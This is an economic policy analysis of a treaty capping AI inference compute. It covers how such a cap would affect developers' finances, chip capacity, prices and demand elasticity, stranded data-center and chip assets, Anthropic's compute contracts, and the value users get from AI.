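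A cap on serving language models would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than rivals with other large businesses. Google could keep paying for training with advertising income even if it earned nothing from serving Gemini, and SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, raised up to $85.7 billion in its own listing in June. Some frontier training might therefore move to these richer companies. A cap on total inference compute would hurt Google and Meta more than a cap on language models alone, because it would also cover the recommender systems that help them sell advertisements.

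Governments could also pay for AI development. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on compute for training, research and internal use, which is small compared with the US defense budget. A government that signed a cap mainly to restrain its rivals might finance more training, particularly if the treaty exempted military work, but one that signed because it feared advanced AI would have little reason to.

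### Where the freed chips would go

A cap on serving could speed up training for a while if the chips that no longer served customers moved to research. In the example where serving is halved, this would have moved up to $1.2 billion of compute to research, increasing Anthropic's research compute by up to 20%. The company would have had less money, but with its present cash it could have kept this up for years.

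Anthropic would have strong commercial reasons to keep developing new models. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of its current revenue comes from models six months old or less. A developer that stopped training to save money would soon have little that customers wanted to buy, so it would probably cut other costs first. Thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Rijo quotes a warning added in the amended filing that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If that is right, chips for internal research agents are becoming more valuable.

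There are two reasons to expect a smaller shift. First, Anthropic could instead give up its short-term compute, which made up about half of its compute bill in the third quarter, and use its cheaper long-term chips for the research it was already doing. Research would then not grow. Second, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing to pace both training and deployment for as long as safety requires. But thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

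A treaty could prevent the shift by also capping research compute. That cap would slow training directly, so the treaty would no longer need to rely on a shortage of money.

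## When would a fixed cap bind, and what would happen to prices?

A cap fixed at today's level would bind once users wanted more output at current prices than the cap allowed. Prices would then rise until enough users cut back. The timing depends partly on what the cap limits, because a cap on chips, watts or FLOP/s lets output grow as chips and software improve, while a cap on tokens does not.

### How much could output still grow?

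The best evidence on chip improvement is Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which Epoch AI published in November 2026. It compares all the AI chips sold up to mid-2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. Li found that the chips' capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while their computing power, measured as peak speed on 8-bit numbers, had grown only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI bases its H100e counts on the same measure of computing power.

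The Russian-language *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. The estimate uses an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once, where each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text that the chip has already processed and about 1,000 new tokens. This is roughly the workload of a coding agent that carries a large program and a record of its own edits from one step to the next.

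Such requests depend heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) divides inference into two stages. The chip first reads the prompt, which is mostly arithmetic. It then writes the reply one token at a time, fetching the model's parameters and its stored notes on the earlier text for each one. A chip's rated speed in FLOP/s is a poor guide to how fast it can fetch this data. By Epoch AI's index, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do eight times as much agent work as the older H200, although its lead in 8-bit speed is much smaller.

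The index excludes software improvements, so the whole 4.6-fold gain came from more and better chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, supplied about 73% of agent capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of computing power. A treaty that froze the world's stock of chips in mid-2025 would have prevented the entire gain, and only software improvements could have raised output.

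A cap in H100e would have forgone less agent capacity. Agent capacity per unit of computing power grew about 1.8-fold (4.6 ÷ 2.6), and companies could have gained some of that growth by swapping old chips for new ones of the same total speed. To gain all of it, a company with a fixed allowance would have had to replace about three-fifths of its fleet in one year to match the world's mix of chips, because chips sold in the previous year supplied about 62% of the world's computing power in mid-2026 (1.6 ÷ 2.6).

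Gains will probably be smaller over the next few years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to have about 2.2 times the agent capacity per chip of the GB300, compared with an eightfold gain in the previous step. The index also measures potential output. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated output.

| Unit of the cap | What could still raise output |
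|---|---|
| The existing chips, with no replacements | Better software, and smaller models that match older, larger ones |
| Number of chips | Software, and replacement with faster chips of any kind |
| FLOP/s or H100e | Software, and replacement with chips that have more memory for the same rated speed |
| Watts | Software, and replacement with chips that do more work per watt |
| Tokens | Nothing, though each token could become more useful |

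How much AI output could grow under a cap in watts is disputed. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) says that its Vera Rubin racks produce up to 30 times as much per megawatt as GB300 racks on coding-agent work. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports a preliminary gain of more than tenfold, which MLCommons, which runs the tests, had not yet confirmed. If Epoch AI's 2.2-fold gain per chip held for the same work, a tenfold gain per watt would mean that the new chip used less than a quarter of the old one's power. More likely, Nvidia's comparison uses conditions that suit the new racks, such as a response speed that the old ones struggle to reach. Over a longer period, the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers rose much more slowly, by about 1.34-fold a year, according to a study by Pilz and colleagues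 cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*.

Software can raise the output of chips that are already installed. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Most big providers probably use it already, though, so under a freeze they would need new techniques for further gains of this kind.

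A cap in tokens would be the tightest of these over time, but tokens vary greatly in the computation they take. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. A treaty that counted all tokens equally would therefore give companies a reason to do nearly the opposite of what supporters of a cap want, by using their allowance on long, difficult requests to the largest models, where each token sells for the most.

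### Falling prices and growing use

Without a cap, the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. This estimate comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The researchers tracked the cost of the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests in mathematics, science and games.

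Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that OpenAI's o3 model reached a certain score on a test of doctoral-level science questions in January 2025 at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question. The method assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest model that can do the job, which real customers don't do. Developers may also train their models specifically for such tests.

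*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that prices per token halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, but have almost no trend for flagship models. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models.

The price of a completed task can rise while token prices fall. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) notes that Anthropic cut one of its token charges by 75% when it released Claude Fable 5.1. On the same test tasks, the new model still cost more per task than its predecessor ($3.69 versus $3.14) because it reasoned at greater length.

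If users were content with last year's abilities, cheaper models could do the same work with less computation, and a cap on chips might not bind for years. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models released in the past six months, which suggests that paying customers move to new models as they appear. The 13-fold figure reflects competition as well as technical progress, so it can't be read as growth in output per chip. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level of performance may briefly charge a premium before rivals force the price down.

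Use has grown about as fast as prices have fallen. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, 480 trillion a year later and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, according to Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence*. The total grew almost 50-fold in the first year and nearly sevenfold in the second. Epoch AI estimated in May that token use worldwide was growing about tenfold a year and inference capacity about 3.4-fold, and concluded that a shortage was likely even without a cap. It stressed that token counts don't show the size of the models used. A tenfold rise in tokens might need only a modest rise in computation if the models are getting smaller.

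### How strongly does demand respond to price?

How far prices would rise under a cap depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price rise cuts use by about 5%.

The largest published data set comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of traffic, finds that a 10% lower price goes with 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This implies an elasticity of about 0.06, which would mean use hardly responds to price.

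We can't use that figure to predict the effect of a cap, because it compares different models at the same time. Expensive models are usually better, so people use them heavily despite the price, and poor models attract few users even at low prices. A cap would raise the price of the same model, along with the prices of its rivals. A useful estimate would have to separate customers who switch models from those who use less AI overall. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examines this distinction using daily data from OpenRouter, but its evidence is descriptive. There seems to be no causal estimate for the market as a whole.

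Trends over time don't settle the elasticity either. If token use grew tenfold in a year because prices fell 13-fold, the elasticity would be about 0.9. But much of the growth came from new abilities, such as working coding agents, and would have happened at constant prices, which lowers the estimate. However, the prices customers actually paid fell much less than 13-fold, which raises it.

Elasticity probably also differs between users. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that independent developers respond strongly to price, consumer chat services moderately, companies that have built AI into their products weakly, and uses that need inference continuously, such as medical diagnosis, least of all. As these last two groups grow, a given shortage would raise prices more. The paper supports its ranking with reasoning but no measurements.

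Demand for computation should be more elastic a year or two into a cap than in its first weeks, because users will have had more time to adjust. For example, a company that pays too much for its customer-service agent can, within a few months, move simple questions to a smaller model that needs fewer chips. An elasticity from 0.5 to somewhat above 1 seems plausible, but that range is a judgment.

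### The price effect

Let A be the amount that users would buy at today's prices, Q the amount that the cap permits and e the elasticity. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then at a price p times today's, users buy A × p^(−e). Sellers can raise the price until this amount equals Q:

A × p^(−e) = Q, so p = (A/Q)^(1/e)

Suppose governments cap inference compute at the amount now in use, measured in H100e. Over the next year, demand at unchanged prices triples, and output per H100e rises 1.8-fold, as it did in Epoch AI's comparison. Users then want 1.67 times as much as the capped chips can produce (3 ÷ 1.8). If e is 1, the price rises about 1.7-fold. If e is 0.5, it rises about 2.8-fold, because 1.67 squared is 2.8.

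A tripling of demand is a cautious assumption given how fast token counts have grown. If demand grew tenfold, users would want 5.6 times the permitted output, and the price would rise 5.6-fold if e is 1 and about 31-fold if e is 0.5. The OpenRouter figure for e, 0.06, implies an absurd price rise of about 5,000-fold even if demand only triples.

The formula also assumes that sellers raise prices. At present they often ration instead, as Anthropic did when it reduced customers' quotas at peak hours. Under rationing, the same gap would lead to refused requests and tighter limits.

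### Who would gain from the shortage?

Sellers' total revenue is price times quantity, which is (A/Q)^(1/e) × Q under the cap and A without it, at unchanged prices. The ratio of capped to uncapped revenue is therefore (A/Q)^(1/e − 1). When the cap binds, A/Q is greater than 1, so the cap reduces revenue only if e is greater than 1.

The table applies this to the example in which demand triples. Current revenue is 100 and uncapped revenue a year later would be 300.

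| Elasticity | Price (today = 1) | Revenue under the cap | Scarcity rent within that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 500 | 320 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 300 | 120 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 253 | 73 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 232 | 52 |

Scarcity rent is the extra income that sellers earn because the limit keeps supply below demand. Here it is any revenue above 180, which is what the permitted output would bring in at today's prices. With an elasticity of 0.5, users would pay 500 for 180 units instead of 300 for 300 units, so sellers would collect two-thirds more money for 40% less output. They wouldn't need to collude, because the treaty would restrict output for all of them.

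Profits would hold up slightly better than revenue, because sellers would save the cost of serving the missing output. At Anthropic's serving cost of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, the break-even elasticity in this example is about 1.1.

Without a cap, prices would probably fall, so users would lose more than a comparison with today's prices suggests. If the price would otherwise have halved, a 1.7-fold rise from today's level makes it 3.3 times what it would have been. The condition for sellers stays the same, because a lower price on the same demand curve raises revenue only where e exceeds 1.

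By the same arithmetic, higher prices would reduce the $8.1 billion of revenue that Anthropic would lose if its serving were halved and prices stayed the same. If the treaty halved every provider's output, the loss would disappear if e were 1. If e were 2, prices would rise about 1.4-fold and the loss would be about $4.8 billion. If only some countries joined, Anthropic's customers could move to providers outside the treaty, so it could raise its prices very little.

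Developers might not keep the rent. OpenAI and Anthropic lease most of their chips, so the chip owners could charge more when contracts came up for renewal. Anthropic already pays extra for short-term capacity. Governments could also take the rent, for example by auctioning shares of the cap. Users would pay the same high prices in each case, but with an auction they might get some of the money back through public budgets.

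### When would a cap at today's level start to bind?

If "today's level" means the compute in use now, the cap would bind as soon as demand grew faster than output per chip. It would bind Anthropic immediately, because the company already has more demand than it can serve.

A cap at the number of chips already sold would leave some slack. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, so the cap would have been 1.25 to 1.67 times the amount in use. If demand grows d-fold and output per H100e grows g-fold each year, the slack runs out after ln(h) ÷ ln(d/g) years, where h is the ratio of the cap to the amount in use. If demand grows no faster than output per H100e, the slack never runs out.

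The table uses 1.8 for g. It is illustrative, and it treats all the chips as if they did the same kind of work.

| Yearly growth in demand at unchanged prices | If 16 million H100e were running | If 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 years | 5 years |
| 3-fold | 5 months | 1 year |
| 10-fold | under 2 months | under 4 months |

When the cap would bind depends far more on how fast demand grows than on the amount of slack, and it also depends on how fast output per chip grows. If the treaty barred replacement chips, and if software raised output per chip only 1.3-fold a year, demand that tripled each year would use up the slack in about three to seven months instead of five to twelve.

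A cap could also bind sooner if use shifts from chatbots to agents, whose longer requests would use up the same chips much sooner. Epoch AI calculated in May that the Blackwell chips alone could serve all the world's tokens with a large open model if requests were short or medium in length. With the longest requests, the chips would struggle to meet even its high estimate of potential demand from software engineers alone.

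That shift has begun. According to figures Heffernan cites from Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter, agent traffic on OpenRouter has grown 37-fold since early February 2026 and human traffic fivefold. Computation has grown less than these figures suggest, because more than 85% of agents' tokens come from text the model has already processed and stored, which takes much less computation to reread. But the number of users puts little limit on how fast demand could grow, because a single engineer can leave dozens of agents running overnight, while people can type only so many questions a day.

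## What would happen to data centers and chips already built or ordered?

If a treaty froze capacity at today's level, chips already running would keep their value, and might gain some because nobody could add more. The losses would fall on ordered chips, half-finished buildings and chip factories. A cut below today's level would also reduce what running chips earn. A cap that tightened on a published schedule would probably cost owners the least, because most chips wear out within about six years.

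A stranded asset is an investment that loses its value before the end of its useful life because rules or markets change. For example, a coal power plant becomes a stranded asset if its owner expects it to run for 40 years but a new law closes it after ten.

### How much money is at stake

The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine large cloud companies will spend about $957 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). That is 106% more than in 2025, which implies about $465 billion that year.

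| Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | $1.04 trillion |
| Those four, Oracle and CoreWeave | over $800 billion | over $1 trillion |
| Those four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

The first row combines the companies' plans for 2026, added up in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), with the average analyst forecast for 2027, which the bank Jefferies gives in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). The second row comes from the rating agency Moody's, as reported in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for instance, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending in the third quarter.

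These companies can no longer pay for everything out of earnings. Moody's calculates that the six in its group generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June, less than they plan to spend. The five largest had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026 and another $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of which is not counted in that debt. About $1 trillion of those commitments are data center leases that have not yet begun.

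Adding every company's commitments together would count some chips twice. When Anthropic promises to rent chips from Google, and Google promises to buy the same chips from a supplier, both companies report a commitment.

Most of the equipment is short-lived. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet, Google's parent, as saying that about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went into servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of about six years. The other 35% went into data centers, whose parts last from seven to 40 years. At Microsoft, about 75% of capital spending goes to short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.

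### Freeze, cut or schedule

| Asset | Freeze at today's capacity | Cut below it | Cap that tightens on a published schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | Keep or gain value | Earn less, unless prices rise enough to make up for idle time | Lose little if the cap falls no faster than chips wear out |
| Chips on order | Useful only as replacements | Almost worthless to the buyer | Buyers can shrink later orders |
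| Half-built sites | Lose most of their value | Lose most of their value, and some finished sites empty too | Builders finish only those that can pay back in time |
| Power plants and grid links | New ones lose their expected customer | Existing ones lose customers too | Still at risk, because they last for decades |
| Chip factories | Sell only replacements | Sell almost nothing until the stock has shrunk | Have time to switch to other chips |

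A freeze would hit chip makers hardest. Buyers now add about 160% to the stock of chips each year. If the stock had grown at that rate for several years, and chips last five years, only about 2% of it would need replacing in the following year. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* reports that Nvidia's data-center business sold $107.6 billion of equipment in its latest quarter, and a strict freeze could remove nearly all of those sales for a few years. Nvidia would keep more of its sales if owners could swap old chips for better ones of the same rated speed. Some factories could also switch to making phone chips, which use similar processes.

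Whether "today's capacity" means chips in use or chips sold also matters to owners. The 4 to 8 million H100e sold but not yet running at the end of 2025 would be worth $125 billion to $250 billion at the price Scher and colleagues use, though the true figure is probably lower because newer chips cost less per unit of computing power. Leaving these chips out of the baseline would still be one of the most expensive decisions in the treaty.

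With a published schedule, owners could comply by not replacing chips as they wear out. But most chips are so new that the stock would shrink slowly at first. On the same assumptions, if companies stopped buying chips today, 6% of the stock would be over five years old after two years, 15% after three, 38% after four and all of it after five. A schedule that never forced owners to shut off working chips would therefore have to stay almost flat for three years and then fall steeply.

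Long notice might also lead companies to rush to build before the limit tightens, especially if they expect shares of the cap to depend on past capacity. Economists worry about a similar effect in climate policy, called the green paradox, in which owners of oil and coal who expect stricter rules later may sell more now.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's compute deals are the best public example of what a developer would still owe after a cap. Tom's Hardware adds up the deals named in Anthropic's October filing to $782 billion to $807 billion. The table sorts those deals by how easily Anthropic could leave them.

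| Can Anthropic leave? | Suppliers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the supplier fails in some way, such as a breach or default | Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale, AMD and a small part of Lambda's deal | about $502 billion |
| Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion |
| Only if Lambda doesn't secure a site in time | Rest of Lambda's deal | $34.9 billion |
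| Not stated | Google and others, for chips delivered in 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion |

Anthropic could leave the SpaceXAI deal fairly cheaply. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so the notice period would cost about $9 billion. It would be stuck with more than 60% of the total.

According to the filing, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases such as Broadcom's, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by mid-2026. Tom's Hardware counts another $245 billion in minimum commitments since then, including leases. A cap adopted at the end of 2025 would have left Anthropic with about a fifth of the minimum payments it had promised by mid-2026.

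Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic itself has. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to about 4% of the minimum purchases it had committed to make.

The latest filing raises Anthropic's compute commitments to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Half is due after 2030, late enough that Anthropic and its suppliers could renegotiate it if a cap came with several years' notice.

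Who loses also depends on whether the treaty restricts the use of chips or their installation. Google and Amazon can charge Anthropic their minimums even if it leaves the chips idle, so a limit on use would hurt Anthropic first. Nscale can bill only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, so a ban on new installations would leave Nscale with chips it couldn't bill for. Tom's Hardware doesn't list a change in the law among the grounds for exit. Large contracts often have a clause for that, and the parties would probably go to court over whether a treaty triggered it.

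### A chip that may run at only half capacity

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and earns $9,000 a year after electricity and other running costs, or $45,000 over its five-year life. Now suppose a cap lets it run at only half its capacity from the second year.

| | No cap | Cap, same prices | Cap, prices rise, elasticity 2 | Cap, prices rise, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
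| Each later year | $9,000 | $4,500 | about $6,400 | $9,000 |
| Total | $45,000 | $27,000 | about $34,500 | $45,000 |
| Total minus purchase price | $15,000 | –$3,000 | about $4,500 | $15,000 |

If prices don't change, the owner loses 40% of the chip's lifetime income and doesn't recover the purchase price. The last two columns assume that every chip faces the same limit and use the price formula from the previous section. With an elasticity of 1, the price of computing doubles, so users pay for the whole loss and the owner loses nothing.

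The example probably overstates the loss at unchanged prices, because a chip normally earns most when it is new. If earnings fell by 30% each year but still totaled $45,000, the cap would take away about 32% of that total and the owner would just recover the chip's price. A cap that blocked new chips would also slow the decline in old chips' value, which happens mainly because better ones arrive.

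### Who would bear the loss

Developers would bear the loss first, because they have promised to pay whether or not they can sell what the chips produce. But no developer could absorb the whole loss. Even after its share sale, Anthropic has enough cash to cover only about a quarter of its commitments. If it ran out of money, the remaining loss would pass to its suppliers.

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google could normally rent unwanted chips to someone else, but under a cap other customers would face the same limit. They could cover the loss with income from their other businesses, but Oracle is less able to do that. It reports $664 billion of contracted future revenue, with OpenAI among its main customers, and plans to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity to build the data centers, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. If those customers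 couldn't pay, Oracle would still have to repay its lenders.

Chip-rental specialists such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda are the most vulnerable, because renting out chips is most of their business and many rely on borrowed money. In the example above, suppose the owner had borrowed $24,000 of the $30,000 at 8% interest, with repayments of about $6,000 a year. Once the cap halved its income to $4,500, the owner could cover the shortfall with savings from the first year for about two more years and would then default. Investors already treat these companies as fragile. CoreWeave and Nebius shares fell about 5% when Microsoft reported late deliveries from such suppliers.

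Lenders have exposure that is hard to see in the developers' accounts. Anthropic leases some of its Google chips from a separate company that borrowed about $35 billion to buy them. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Forkast puts all such debt behind Anthropic's chips at $71 billion, which seems to include a second deal that was still preliminary. It describes Broadcom's guarantee as a backstop on the chips' resale value. That protects lenders well if one customer fails, but a cap would lower the resale value of every chip just as Anthropic had trouble paying. Broadcom could then have to cover the full guarantee at once. It also owns Anthropic shares and would lose some of its chip sales.

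Ordinary savers have a stake in this investment, mostly without choosing to. Companies raised $368 billion for AI investment in 2026 by selling investment-grade bonds, according to JPMorgan estimates in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). Pension funds and insurers are among the usual buyers of such bonds, and they also own technology shares through index funds. Anthropic could soon join the Nasdaq-100 index, The Tech Portal reports, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares. None of these sources estimates how much of this debt and stock pension funds hold.

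Power companies take longer to recover their money than anyone else here. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a 2025 report written with support from OpenAI, warns that spending on the electricity grid for AI could raise prices for existing customers. If a data center closed after three years, local customers might keep paying for a substation that was no longer needed. AI companies can limit this risk by paying in advance. Anthropic has promised to cover the full cost of grid upgrades that connect its data centers, though IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that it is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centers. Power plants are a safer investment than grid connections because they can sell to other customers, and CSIS finds that the United States has almost no spare generating capacity.

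Local governments would lose tax revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, depends heavily on taxes on the computers inside them. Those taxes would shrink as the equipment lost value, but the county would still have to run the schools it had expanded.

### What would soften the loss

Owners could most easily limit their losses by finding another use for the chips. If a treaty capped only inference, they could rent the chips out for training, and the loss might be small. If it capped both, they would have to turn to scientific computing, such as weather simulation, but that market is much smaller and some AI chips are poorly suited to it. The buildings and grid connections have more alternative uses, though an ordinary data center needs far less power than one full of AI chips.

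Higher prices caused by scarcity could make up for much of the loss under a cut, as the chip example shows. However, chip owners with long fixed-price leases could not charge those prices until the leases ended.

Governments could also compensate owners directly. Suppose the four largest American cloud companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and 65% of it buys servers and networking equipment with a six-year life. If a cap idled half of that equipment after one year, the unrecovered cost would be about $200 billion. This estimate covers only one year's purchases by four companies, and it includes some equipment that does not run AI.

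One small precedent is Germany's agreement to pay two coal companies €4.35 billion for closing their lignite plants early. In the United States, the government generally has to pay when it takes property, but usually not when a new rule makes the property less profitable.

Giving existing owners free shares of the cap would be cheaper for taxpayers, because users would fund the compensation through higher prices. Either kind of compensation needs a cutoff date. Without one, companies could keep building during the negotiations and claim compensation for the new facilities.

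Part of the loss might happen without a treaty. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Jefferies' strategist Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak in 2026. If he is right, some of the losses blamed on a cap adopted in 2027 would have happened anyway, and owners would have a strong incentive to claim compensation for them. Moody's, however, expects demand for AI computing to hold up over the next year.

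### How this compares with fossil fuels

Climate policy researchers have studied a similar problem for longer. *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Semieniuk et al., 2022) estimated that a plausible change in expectations about climate policy would cost owners of oil and gas production more than $1 trillion in future profits. It traced ownership through 1.8 million companies and found that most of the risk falls on private investors in rich countries, with a large part held through pension funds and financial markets. Nobody seems to have traced the ownership of AI assets this way, although the debts behind Anthropic's chips suggest it would be worth doing.

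AI hardware should be easier to phase out than oil fields or coal plants, because a five-year notice period covers the life of most chips but only a fraction of the life of a coal plant. Notice would protect share prices less, because they include profits that investors expect from equipment nobody has built yet. Share prices can also fall sharply without a treaty. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that the big cloud companies lost almost $900 billion in combined market value after their third-quarter results, because investors worried about the cost of AI. That is more than the four largest will spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

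## What would users lose?

Contracts and accounts show much of what companies would lose under a cap but little of what users would lose, because many people pay nothing for AI and many others get far more from it than they pay. Surveys put the loss to Americans at about $180 billion a year if every AI tool disappeared at once. If a cap instead removed a fifth of paid use, and prices determined which uses were cut, the loss would be about 19% of current spending. It would be much larger if the cap cut deeply, removed uses regardless of how much people valued them, or held back fast growth.

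### What people would accept to give AI up

Consumer surplus is the value users get from a service beyond what they pay for it. If someone would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot that costs $20, the surplus is $30. If the chatbot is free, the surplus is the full $50, none of which appears in sales figures.

Economists ask people how much money they would take to give up a service for a while, an amount called willingness to accept. This amount is already net of the price, because a subscriber who gives up the service also stops paying the fee.

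Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They fitted a curve to the share of people who refused each amount. The area under the curve gives the average value per user, and the median is the offer that half of users would accept.

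| Survey | Users | Average value per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 82 million | about $99 | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | 99 million | $98 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115 million | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | more than in March | slightly less than in March | $183 billion |

The 2024 total comes from a Wall Street Journal article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The article compares the total with about $7 billion of US revenue from generative AI that year. The average in the table is the total divided by the number of users given by the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), which also puts the total at about 0.33% of US GDP. The latest figures come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the research. Since March, all of the growth has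 come from new users.

The value users place on AI is very unevenly distributed. In March 2026 half of users would have given up AI for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. The method values AI at exactly $500 for each user who refused that amount, so this 12% accounts for about $60 of the $124.50 average.

Nobody in these surveys gave anything up, and people often name larger sums when no real money is involved. People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the figures don't show what users would pay if a cap raised prices. The samples of 1,491 people in 2025 and 1,908 in 2026 came from Prolific, an online panel whose members may be keener on technology than most people.

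Other features make the totals too low. The $500 ceiling cuts off the highest values, the totals count only users aged 18 to 64, and losing AI for a year could be worse than losing it for twelve separate months. The 2025 median is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as both $3.39 and $2.27. I trust the rough size of these estimates, and the finding that a minority of users accounts for most of the value, more than any single total.

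### Evidence from work

About half of the people in the March survey used AI for their jobs, and their answers probably leave out most of what their employers gain. Studies of work measure some of that gain, but adding their results to the survey totals would count part of the value twice.

In a regular US survey, workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week estimate how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that the time saved rose from 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in spring 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that by then 39.2% of workers used AI for work in a typical week. Those users therefore saved about 5.5% of their hours, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week.

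That is almost the same saving per user as the 5.4% that *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported more than a year earlier. Most of the growth came from more people using AI. The answers are guesses, and a worker may count hours spent on a report that nobody would have written without AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which links surveys to Danish labor records, also finds that workers report benefits. But in a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had saved them time.

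Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is one of the few real cuts in access. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal, and found that losing ChatGPT reduced Italians' coding output on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by 6.4%. An earlier study of the ban, which the paper also discusses, looked only at the four days before and after it began. It found no clear overall effect, and less experienced programmers did better without the chatbot. Both results concern one product in 2023. People now hand whole tasks to AI agents, so a similar ban could reduce their output much more.

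Recent evidence on coding shows that AI use can grow without a matching rise in output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to check. Pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold, and the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold rise to AI in their main estimate.

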